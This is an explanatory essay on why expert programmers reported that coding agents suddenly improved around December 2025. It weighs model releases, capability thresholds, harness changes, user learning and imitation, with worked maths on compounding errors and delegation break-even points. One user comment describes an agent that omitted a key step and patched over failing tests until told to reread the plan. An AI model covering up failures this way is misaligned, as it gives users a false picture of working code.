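# Model Jumps or User Learning? How to Read Expert Users' Reports of Sudden AI Progress

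## Why expert users changed their minds about coding agents, and what could explain it

Coding agents are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human input. Programmers widely adopted them in 2025, and around the end that year many experienced programmers changed their minds about them within a few weeks. Those who had found agents clumsy in the autumn, or good only for routine jobs, were leaving most of their coding to them by January.

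Such reports by skilled users about what AI can do in their own work (practitioner testimony) matter for forecasting AI. Skilled users try new systems on real tasks, often before researchers have designed a test for them, and they know what good work in their field looks like. But a user's opinion also depends on when they last tried a system, on which tasks, with how much practice, and on what colleagues were saying at the time. So a sudden change of opinion can come from a sudden change in the models, from steady progress that passed the point where delegating work became worthwhile, or from users learning to work differently.

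A coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text and code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. It lets the model open files, run programs and see the results, repeating this in a loop until the job ends. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are models that run inside them. Autocomplete, an older use of AI in programming, only suggests the next few lines while a person types. Finished work usually enters a shared project as a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

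### Karpathy's reversal

The best-documented change of mind is that of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 17 October 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that nobody yet gives agents the work of an employee or an intern because "they just don't work", and he guessed that fixing this would take about a decade. He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, some 8,000 lines of code that build a simple clone of ChatGPT from start to finish, and agents had helped very little. They kept treating his code as if it were conventional. For example, he had written his own routine to keep eight graphics processors in step during training, and the models kept trying to bring back the standard component he had deliberately left out. He found agents "not net useful" for that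 project and called autocomplete his "sweet spot".

Journalists later compared "they just don't work" with Karpathy's statements from the winter, which makes the reversal look larger than it was. In October he was already using Claude and Codex every day. He thought they were good at writing repetitive boilerplate code. He had also let them do part of a rewrite in Rust, a language he knew less well, where an existing version and a set of tests protected him from mistakes. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out the day after the interview that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like a digital employee, which differed from Willison's own definition. The change over the winter was that Karpathy handed more of his own coding to these tools.

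His tone had changed by just after Christmas. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post of 27 December 2025, quotes him as saying that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had appeared over roughly the past year. Failing to do so felt "decidedly like skill issue". Almost everything on his list of things to master (subagents, memory, permissions, plugins and a dozen more) is part of the harness.

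The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports his account from late January. In November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents, and in December those shares were reversed. He thought Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. But he said agents now made conceptual mistakes like a hasty junior developer's, instead of syntax errors, and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The main benefit for him was taking on projects that had not been worth the effort before, rather than speed.

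By late February, Karpathy was putting it more starkly. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that the change had come "not gradually". His example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. In April, at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a gathering of founders and researchers, he added that he had been on a break in December and had more time than usual. He said the pieces of code the agents wrote came out fine, so he asked for bigger ones. Those came out fine too, and at some point he could not remember when he had last corrected one.

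In December Karpathy blamed himself for not having mastered a year's worth of tools, but two months later he credited a sudden change in the models. Both explanations may be true, but the later one is the one people repeat. The growth of trust he described in April would take some weeks even if the models had changed in a day.

The tasks also differ. A dashboard is much closer than nanochat to boilerplate, which he had already trusted agents with in October. By March 2026 he had agents working on nanochat itself, which is better evidence that the systems had changed. In *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"*, Willison describes this setup, called autoresearch, in which a coding agent runs hundreds of semi-autonomous experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. Even this is easier for an agent than writing nanochat was, since the agent can measure whether each experiment helped.

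### Other users, other causes

Some converts are certain that the agents themselves improved. Max Woolf, a programmer and self-described skeptic of coding agents, wrote in February 2026 that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" than coding models from just months earlier. He kept trying to make them fail with tasks that would have taken him months, and they kept succeeding. Paul Ford, who once ran a software consultancy, told readers of The New York Times the same month that Claude Code had "suddenly got much better" in November. Willison collects both accounts under a tag for the November turning point, which naturally selects for people who noticed one. Woolf's projects also grew step by step, as they tend to when people are learning a tool, from small scripts that fetch YouTube metadata to a Rust version of scikit-learn, the standard machine-learning library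 for Python.

Willison himself came closest to running an experiment. He had early access to Opus 4.5 the weekend before its release and used it in Claude Code on sqlite-utils, a software library. Over two days the model did most of the work on changes to 39 files. His access ended on Sunday evening with a few issues still open, so he switched back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace" (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). He was using the same harness on the same project, and he noticed no difference between the models. He concluded that his tasks had been too easy to tell them apart, and regretted that he no longer kept a list of problems just beyond what the best models could do.

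Six weeks later, on 4 January, Willison (2026) wrote that the models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems opened up at once. In a talk in May, which the blogger sahilds1 (2026) excerpts, he said that the real news from November was that coding agents "got good", and that this had taken a little while to become clear. His earlier and later judgments are consistent if the problems that separate the two models only came up in the weeks after the release. They are also consistent if he had read many posts like Karpathy's in the meantime, and we can't tell from his account which explanation is right.

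Other users describe a slower change or switched earlier. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, a researcher who works with Codex estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding effort in August and about 60% some months later, and reports improvements in the summer and again in December and January. Armin Ronacher (2025), a veteran open-source developer, was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off" by June 2025. Tim Dettmers (2026) had been automating his own work for eight months when he published his advice in *Use agents or be left behind* in January. Ronacher and Dettmers switched months before Opus 4.5 existed, so the November releases cannot explain why they did.

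Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, attributes his change of mind mainly to working differently. Claude Code did not impress him at first because he had to touch up everything it produced, which took longer than doing the job himself. Then he forced himself to do his work twice, once by hand and once by pushing an agent to reach the same result without seeing his solution. Hashimoto (2026) writes in *My AI Adoption Journey* that this was "excruciating", but "expertise formed". He learned to split work into small, clear tasks, to separate planning from execution, and to give the agent a way to check its own output. He also saved time by learning which tasks not to give to agents.

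At that stage he felt no faster than without AI. The gains came later, when he started agents in the last half hour of the day, gave them the issues they would almost certainly solve, and changed their instructions or tools each time they made a mistake. Hashimoto names no model release as a turning point in this account. But he says in a footnote that models improve so fast that he must keep revising his sense of what they will fail at. His progress was therefore not purely a learning curve (the improvement that comes with practice when the tool stays the same).

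Dan Luu similarly concludes, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, that a reasonable setup matters at least as much as the latest model when searching for bugs. An acquaintance of his had spent a day sorting through poor bug reports that Anthropic had produced with Mythos, a model then unavailable to the public. Luu was using a model he believed was somewhat weaker, with better checks around it, and found a steady stream of bugs with no known false positives.

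Users may also have had to unlearn old assumptions. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Karpathy's post in December that newer colleagues, even recent graduates, in a way use the model most effectively, because they lack "legacy memories" of what older models could not do. In an example quoted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, Cherny was hunting a memory leak the old way, with a profiler, while a colleague asked Claude to take a snapshot of the program's memory and look for objects that should no longer be there. Claude found the fault on the first attempt and opened a pull request.

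Cherny has an interest in promoting his product, and this is one anecdote. But if experience with old models makes people underrate new ones, as his remark suggests, then experts change their minds when they look at the models again, which may be some time after the models became capable. Forecasters call such a gap between ability and use a deployment overhang.

Not everyone who tried coding agents again was persuaded. In the comments under the same post, a user of Opus 4.5 described asking it to restore a session after a client lost its connection to a server. The agent proposed a plan that would not have worked, so the user supplied a correct one. The agent then left out the essential step. When tests revealed the omission, it patched over the problem until the user told it to reread the plan.

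People who receive agents' work also saw the change. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. During 2025 strangers flooded the project with junk security reports written with AI, and on 1 February 2026 curl shut down its bug bounty, the program that paid for valid reports. That month AI was still producing many bad reports for curl, and occasionally finding a flaw that other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). In March the project resumed taking reports through the platform HackerOne, and Stenberg wrote that the junk had stopped (post reproduced by API Evangelist, 2026). By late May reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and he rated their quality "way higher than ever before" (Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). Ending the payments removed a motive for sending junk, so part of the improvement may reflect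 a change in who was submitting reports, but that does not explain why the number of good reports rose.

Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, was similarly surprised in early March to learn that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He announced that he would have to "revise my opinions" about generative AI. Unlike in Karpathy's case, neither man's own skill with agents can explain what he saw, though the skill of the people who ran the agents still could.

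The shift in security work seems to have come in spring 2026, and the user tptacek said the same in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. A single jump in November would not by itself explain why the date differs between fields.

### What changed at the same time

The winter of 2025–26 makes a poor natural experiment, because so much changed within a few weeks.

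| When | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | Anthropic releases Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code 2.0 | Model and harness |
| 12 November | OpenAI announces GPT-5.1 | Model |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | Model |
| 19 November | OpenAI makes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the default in Codex | Model, and how it handles long jobs |
| 24 November | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 | Model and price |
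| December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | Model |
| Late December | Christmas and New Year holidays | Users' free time |
| February 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 and OpenAI releases Codex 5.3 | Model |

Willison (2026) writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the title of "best" model changed hands five times among the three big providers in November alone, but admits that the title depends mostly on impressions. Some releases also changed more than raw ability. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as the previous Opus, with the price per million tokens (word fragments) falling from $15 to $5 for input and from $75 to $25 for output. A user who had rationed the strongest model could now leave it running. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to shorten its own working history whenever it ran out of room, so that it could continue with jobs that would earlier have failed for lack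 of space. Claude Code already did something similar in the harness, so a user who saw agents last longer on a task could not easily tell whether the model or the harness was responsible.

Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, thinks the holidays that followed reinforced the change, because people who had been too busy at work to play with AI had a couple of weeks to try the new models (*November Inflection*, 2026). Holiday projects also suit agents, since they tend to be personal and new, without existing code to work around or customers who could be affected by mistakes.

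Errors of memory also make the sequence harder to establish. Willison, in his January note, and Fowler, in May, both place GPT-5.2 in November, although it came out in December. The error matters little by itself, but if careful observers misplace a release by a few weeks, we cannot use their recollections to determine whether their own work changed with Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 or with the holiday.

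### Candidate explanations

The accounts and the calendar suggest seven explanations:

- Model jump: the models of November and December 2025 were clearly better than the existing trend predicted.
- Steady progress across a threshold: the models improved at their usual pace and passed a capability threshold, the level of reliability above which a kind of work becomes worth delegating.
- Better harness: Claude Code, Codex and similar software got more out of whatever model they ran.
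- User learning: people became better at choosing tasks, writing instructions and setting up checks, or dropped habits they had formed with weaker models.
- Free time to retest: the holidays gave busy people the hours, and the small projects, on which to try again what they had dismissed.
- Imitation: people tried agents, and perhaps judged them more kindly, because colleagues they respected were praising them.
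- A change in who speaks up: most opinions stayed where they were, while enthusiasts posted more and doubters posted less.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and some participants think so. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani (writing as addyo) credits models, written specifications, connections to other tools and better workflows. He suspects that reversals like Karpathy's happen more in new or personal projects than in old code bases. Free time hardly conflicts with the other explanations. It would explain why so many people changed their minds in the same fortnight, but they still had to find something in the agents that they had not found before. Imitation is the hardest to detect in first-hand accounts, since few people say that they imitated others. Dettmers does open his post by telling readers that they probably fear missing out, and he supposes that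 some of them have tried Claude Code and wondered why the magic fails for them.

Forecasters need to separate the model effect, the part of a gain that comes from the new model while users' behavior stays the same, from the user effect, the part that comes from users changing what they do. That requires holding either the model or the behavior constant. Of the people quoted above, only Willison did this, for one Sunday evening.

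The standard way to isolate a cause is a randomized trial. Researchers randomly choose which people may use AI, or on which tasks they may use it, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. Because each trial covers a limited number of people and tasks, researchers report each estimate with a range called a confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, a stated share of these intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. Suppose a trial finds that AI saves 10% of working time, with an interval from a 5% loss to a 25% saving. The best guess is that AI helps, but the data do not rule out that it slowed people down.

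## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden change of view

Even if the models got a little better each month, users might notice almost nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once. This explanation, steady progress across a threshold, is the hardest of the seven to picture, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

### Small errors compound over long tasks

Suppose each step in a coding agent's loop succeeds with probability q, a job has n steps, and one failed step ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability qⁿ. With an error rate of 2% per step, a 50-step job succeeds 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). With an error rate of 1%, the same job succeeds 61% of the time. A user who hands over whole jobs would see an agent that usually failed become one that usually succeeds, even though the improvement would be hard to notice in single steps.

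*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to work out how long a job an agent can finish. If the agent has probability q of getting each step right, it can finish a job of up to about ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps at least half the time. That is 34 steps when q is 98%, 69 when it is 99%, and 138 when it is 99.5%. On a short test, those scores look like progress levelling off, but the length of job the agent can finish roughly doubles each time.

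The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues found that errors are not independent in some models. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of even Qwen3-32B, the best in that comparison, fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering were not. A user who switched to a reasoning model could therefore see long jobs improve far more than short ones.

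Recovering from errors matters at least as much. An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps but notices and repairs half of its errors does as well as one with a 1% error rate, and finishes 61% of 50-step jobs. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes 90%. A harness that runs the tests after every change can therefore improve results as much as a better model can. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the research organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes, whereas older ones repeated the same failed action.

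METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a simple mathematical model fits METR's results: an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

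On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is about a seventh. Ord used the seven-month doubling time METR then reported to calculate that agents would reach any given task length at 80% reliability about a year after reaching it at 50%, and at 90% about two years after. So two users who watch the same models could change their minds a year apart if they need different levels of reliability. This may partly explain why Ronacher was working almost hands-off in June 2025 but Karpathy was not until December.

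In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that these data cannot establish such a decline, because they never include the same task at several lengths. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and half have one of four hours. The average success rate is then 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. A single half-life that fits the 45% would predict only 20% on two-hour tasks, so the failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Using repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence of a decline. For five leading models, the results leaned towards a rising failure rate, under assumptions that cannot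 be checked against the data.

This affects how sudden an improvement should feel. If Ord's later curve is right, doubling an agent's horizon raises a 36% success rate to about 51%, not 61%. If failure rates rise within a task, the improvement is sharper than in the simple example. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests this more directly by varying task length over 10,664 runs. Compounding at a constant rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance stayed level up to a critical length and then dropped steeply, with strong models almost perfect before the drop. A user whose tasks were just over that length would see a very abrupt change when a new model raised it.

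### When delegation starts to pay

A user doesn't need to know an agent's exact success rate, only whether handing over a job takes less time than doing it. Let T be the time the job takes by hand, s the time to specify it and check the result, and c the time to clean up after a failure. The agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the user cleans up and does the job by hand. Delegation saves time on average when

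s + (1 − p)(T + c) < T, which is the same as p > (s + c)/(T + c).

Suppose a job takes four hours by hand, while giving it to an agent takes one hour to specify and check, plus two hours to clean up if the agent fails. Using the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds more than half the time, since (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. If practice halves the time for specifying, checking and cleaning up, the threshold drops to (0.5 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.3.

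| User | Success rate | Threshold | Average time with the agent | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpractised, old model | 0.45 | 0.5 | 4.3 hours | 4 hours |
| Unpractised, new model | 0.55 | 0.5 | 3.7 hours | 4 hours |
| Another user, before practice | 0.40 | 0.5 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| The same user and model, after practice | 0.40 | 0.3 | 3.5 hours | 4 hours |

Both users can truthfully report that agents suddenly work. The unpractised user is right to credit the new model, but the other user has had the same model throughout and gained more time.

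*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that this kind of switch is general. In its model, the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work delegated, so it is always best to delegate all of the work or none of it. A small change in the worker's ability or the AI's can therefore switch the best choice among working by hand, delegating with checks, and delegating without checks.

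The time saved changes less abruptly. In the table, the new model turns an average loss of 18 minutes into an average gain of 18 minutes on a four-hour job. That change is modest, so crossing the threshold can explain why people start delegating but not, by itself, why some report enormous gains.

OpenAI's GDPval, a test made of professional tasks from 44 occupations, shows how gradual improvement can take a model past the point where using it would save experts time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated that experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. It then calculated how fast experts would work if they tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the task whenever it fell short. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons with human work, and using it would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. With o4-mini,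 which won 29.1%, they would have worked at 1.02 times normal speed, and with GPT-5, which won 39%, at 1.12 times. The break-even point is a win rate near 28%, which OpenAI's models passed while improving roughly in a straight line on this test.

These figures assume that failures take no time to clean up. If each one took an hour, the break-even point would rise to about 37%. Using o3, which won 35.2% of comparisons, would then have wasted time, and using GPT-5 would have saved very little.

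Many users retry after a failure before they take over. If every attempt has the same chance of success, retrying doesn't move the break-even point, but it increases both the time lost below it and the time saved above it. In the four-hour example, a user who keeps retrying needs 4.7 hours on average at a success rate of 0.45, and 3.5 hours at 0.55. On GDPval, unlimited retries lower GPT-4o's figure from 0.87 to 0.46 and raise GPT-5's from 1.12 to 1.39. So persistent users should notice a larger change when a model passes the break-even point. But real agents tend to fail the same task repeatedly, which limits what retrying can achieve. Zhao cites a finding that, in METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

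Users can gain more from AI by delegating larger pieces of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. When the AI does a block of steps on its own, a person has to check only the last output. Suppose each step takes an hour by hand and the agent gets 90% of steps right. Specifying and checking the work takes an hour regardless of the block's length, and if the agent fails, the user redoes the whole block by hand. Delegating one step takes 1.1 hours on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand. Delegating four steps at once takes 2.4 hours on average instead of four. The agent is equally good in both cases, but a cautious user who delegates only single steps will conclude that it saves no time.

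Demirer and colleagues find that for any fixed way of dividing up the work, better AI lowers costs smoothly. But once quality passes certain levels, longer blocks become worthwhile and the best division changes abruptly. In April, Karpathy described asking for bigger and bigger pieces, which fits this pattern well. Larger pieces of code take longer to check, so the example somewhat overstates the advantage of long blocks.

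A user's skill affects every term of the rule. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the same trade-off in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. Clearer instructions raise the chance of success, better feedback reduces the number of attempts, and knowing the subject makes checking quicker. He calculates that with GPT-5.2, which tied with or beat the experts on 72% of GDPval tasks, trying the model on every seven-hour task would save a person about three hours per task. GDPval's figures don't account for this learning. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people review faster as they become familiar with a task and improve their prompts after a failure.

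Users can also cut s by checking less, which can be mistaken for skill until the errors turn up. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when a careful worker should stop checking. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to put right if it slips through. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves. This is a second threshold, which a careful worker approaches gradually, spending less time on checks as the error rate falls. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is this low, the worker would need to check 352 pieces of work in a row without finding an error, and few people can do that within weeks of changing their minds.

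Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI system reviewed financial briefs that another AI had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment shows how someone who has come to trust agents could work faster and feel vindicated while the quality of the work fell, though it does not show that programmers behave this way.

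Thresholds differ between tasks and users, so an improving model crosses them at different times. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a similar threshold for preferring an agent to a chatbot, which depends on how bad a failure would be on each task. As agents become more reliable, the share of tasks worth giving them can therefore grow gradually. The share of users who switch can also grow gradually. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, a model that improved from 0.45 to 0.55 would win over a quarter of them. Thresholds can explain why one person switches within a week, but for thousands of people to switch in the same few weeks, they must have had something in common, such as similar tasks, a new release, a holiday or the same posts to read.

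### Users who retest rarely

How often people try the agents also affects how much change they see. If time horizons double every four months, a user who comes back after six months finds a horizon 2.8 times as long (2^1.5). METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would be 2.6 times as long.

If an agent has a constant failure rate, it completes a job twice as long as its 50% horizon 25% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the success rate on that job rises over the next six months to 31%, 38%, 44%, 50%, 56% and 61%. A user who tries such jobs every month sees gradual improvement, while one who gave up at 25% and returns six months later sees the agent succeed more often than not. By then the success rate is also well past the threshold in the four-hour example, so the returning user misses the period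 when delegation saved only a few minutes.

Even the monthly user may miss the gradual improvement. For someone who delegates 20 such jobs a month, luck alone will move the success rate by about 11 percentage points either way, which is more than the real monthly improvement. The user may conclude that something has changed only after several months or one striking success.

The delegation rule also makes long gaps in use likely. Agents below the threshold waste time, so people who have found this out have good reason to stop using them, and then they learn nothing about the next model. Colleagues without those bad experiences don't have that problem, as Cherny said of the recent graduates on his team. A release that gets a lot of attention, or a free fortnight, can bring many lapsed users back at once. Each then compares the latest model with the one they remember, which may be several releases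 old.

### Three different jumps

People who say that agents "suddenly got good" may be making any of three claims:

- A jump in the model: the new release does better than the existing trend predicts, on the same tasks and with the same harness and user.
- A threshold in usefulness: for some kind of work, the agent's success rate has passed (s + c)/(T + c), because the agent improved or because the user's costs fell.
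- A jump in belief: the user's estimate of what agents can do has changed, perhaps long after the agents did.

Any of these can happen without the other two. Willison switched back to Sonnet 4.5 on that Sunday evening and noticed no difference in usefulness. Hashimoto crossed a threshold largely by changing how he worked. And a belief can change because of a friend's recommendation, or because of which attempts a person happens to remember. *The Futzing Fraction*, a 2025 post on the programmer Glyph's blog, compares prompting to playing a slot machine. In its example, people remember the ten-minute prompt that saved them four hours and forget the six hours of ten-minute prompts that came before it.

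Even people who track AI progress professionally can change their beliefs quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes making forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and finding a month later that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 19% in a month. Either progress was much faster than that or the forecasts were too low from the start, and we can't tell which from the change of mind alone.

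For some questions, usefulness is what matters. A company deciding whether to pay for coding agents needs to know whether they save its programmers time, whatever the cause. The same goes for an economist predicting how much code AI will write next year, or for a maintainer like Stenberg who has to deal with the reports that agents produce. A steady trend can give these people false comfort, because large changes in behaviour can follow from it without warning.

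A forecaster's response to a sudden change of view should depend on its cause. If the models jumped, progress may have sped up, and the forecaster should consider moving later forecast dates earlier. If steady progress crossed a threshold, the old trend still holds, and the change of view is not evidence of acceleration. Tasks twice as long should then become worth delegating about one doubling time later, provided that checking and clean-up take proportionally longer. If users learned, their gains should level off with practice, and colleagues could get the same benefit from the model they already have.

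A chart of time horizons can't show the date of a crossing either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The chart also omits s and c, which depend on the user.

### Do metrics create the jumps?

Researchers argued about sudden improvement in language models well before coding agents existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tests, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did much better.

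In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. The same compounding formula explains how. If a model scores a point only when all ten symbols of an answer are right, then improving from 80% to 95% on each symbol raises its score from 11% to 60%. Accuracy per symbol improves smoothly over the same period. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models still lack, adds that a curve like xⁿ looks most like a jump when researchers test only a few models along it. Users who seldom retest have much the same problem because they also see only a few points on the curve.

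Du and colleagues (2024) challenged the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objecting that some smooth metrics reward things other than the ability in question. One of these is the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer, so lower scores are better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts full confidence in the same option scores 1.5 on average, and one that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75, though neither does better than chance. Du and colleagues found that abilities appeared once a model's loss, its average error in predicting text during training, fell below a certain threshold, and they still saw this threshold when they used continuous metrics.

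*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects that some jumps remain when the metric changes, for instance in modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the question also concerns what a metric means for actual mastery of the task, not only its mathematical form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still presents the question as contested.

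That debate was mostly about models of different sizes, whereas users compare releases a few months apart, but part of it still applies. A programmer who needs working code is using an all-or-nothing metric. For that programmer, the rise from 36% to 61% is real because far more jobs get finished, but it doesn't show that the model's underlying ability jumped.

Time horizons have the same problem. METR's method treats each doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI systems and finds that the steps are unequal. It concludes that a rise in a model's horizon from 4 to 15 minutes may reflect quite a small improvement.

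## What research on practice and adoption predicts

As the models changed in late 2025, users were also getting more practice, companies were adapting their routines, and people who had adopted coding agents could persuade colleagues to do the same. Psychologists and economists had already studied these processes in older skills and technologies. Their findings suggest what learning and imitation should look like in the data, and where the patterns should differ from those produced by better models.

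### How people improve with practice

People who repeat a task usually improve fast at first and slowly later. Psychologists often describe this with the power law of practice:

t(n) = m + a × n⁻ᵇ

Here t(n) is the time the nth attempt takes, m is the time that no amount of practice can remove, a is the time that practice can remove, and b sets how quickly practice removes it. Suppose a new user needs four hours to specify and check an agent's work on a large job, m is one hour, and b is 0.5. The fourth such job takes 2.5 hours, the 25th takes 1.6 and the 100th takes 1.3. The time per job falls by 2.4 hours over the first 25 jobs and by only 0.3 hours over the next 75.

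If everyone learned like this, a sudden improvement in an experienced user's results would point to a change in the tool. Gradual improvement with practice might still reach the point where delegating becomes worthwhile, but the benefit would grow slowly. But the formula describes group averages much better than it describes individuals.

*Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analyzed 25,280 learning curves from Lumosity, a website of mental exercises run by Hardy's employer. Each curve covered someone's first 500 rounds of an exercise, such as deciding whether a symbol matches the one shown two steps earlier. The average curve for each exercise followed a single power law almost perfectly, but most individual curves fit better as two or more power laws joined end to end, as if the person had begun a new practice curve partway through. Scores dropped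 at 78% of these joins, but in more than 80% of cases, the new curve overtook the old one's projected path within 50 rounds.

Donner and Hardy interpret the joins as changes of strategy, though they could see only the scores. The rounds were so short that 50 of them took less than an hour. A large job for a coding agent takes much longer, so if recovery depends on the number of attempts, a similar setback could last for weeks.

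Averages hide these breaks because people have them at different times. Suppose 1,000 users each discover a better method at some point in a ten-month period, and each goes from 40% to 70% success that day. If the discoveries are spread evenly, the average rises by three points a month and no month stands out. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports this effect in people learning to sort items by a rule. Their performance jumped by about 41 percentage points over six trials, but ordinary learning curves made the change look gradual.

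So a smooth average across users doesn't rule out sudden learning by individuals. A sudden jump in the average suggests a shared cause, because independent discoveries would rarely fall on the same date. That cause could be a popular post as easily as a new model.

### Plateaus, dips and leaps

In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt (2017) offer a way to spot people inventing new methods. Such a person stops improving for a while (a plateau), gets worse while trying a different method (a dip), and then performs better than they would have through steady practice (a leap). They argue that researchers should look closely at the dips, because that is when people are exploring.

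Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, document an example from a video game. Nine students each played 248 five-minute games of Space Fortress, in which the player flies a small ship, shoots at a fortress and deals with mines that chase the ship. The average score rose along a typical practice curve, but that curve matched none of the nine players. One player stopped improving between hours 15 and 18, got worse in hour 19 and improved sharply in hour 20.

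In the bad hour, this player flew less precisely and missed more shots, but destroyed as many targets as before. Destefano and Gray infer from the game's records that the player was practicing a new way of flying, which involved holding fire when the fortress was ready to be destroyed, waiting for a mine to appear, and then destroying both within a second of each other. The player used this trick far more often in hour 20. The game hadn't changed, so a better tool can't explain the leap.

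Some dips don't lead to improvement. The same player had earlier tried to destroy the fortress so quickly that no mines would appear. The score fell by about 20%, and the player dropped the idea immediately. Destefano and Gray chose players whose discoveries were visible in the records, so their examples show that leaps happen but not how common they are.

Hashimoto's account of learning to use agents follows a similar pattern, with an "excruciating" period of doing his work twice before the gains came. Karpathy mentioned no such period before December, which a better model explains more naturally than a new method does. This is weak evidence, though, because a user can skip the dip by copying a method someone else has worked out, and someone on holiday may not care about a few slow days.

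### Why companies may see gains late

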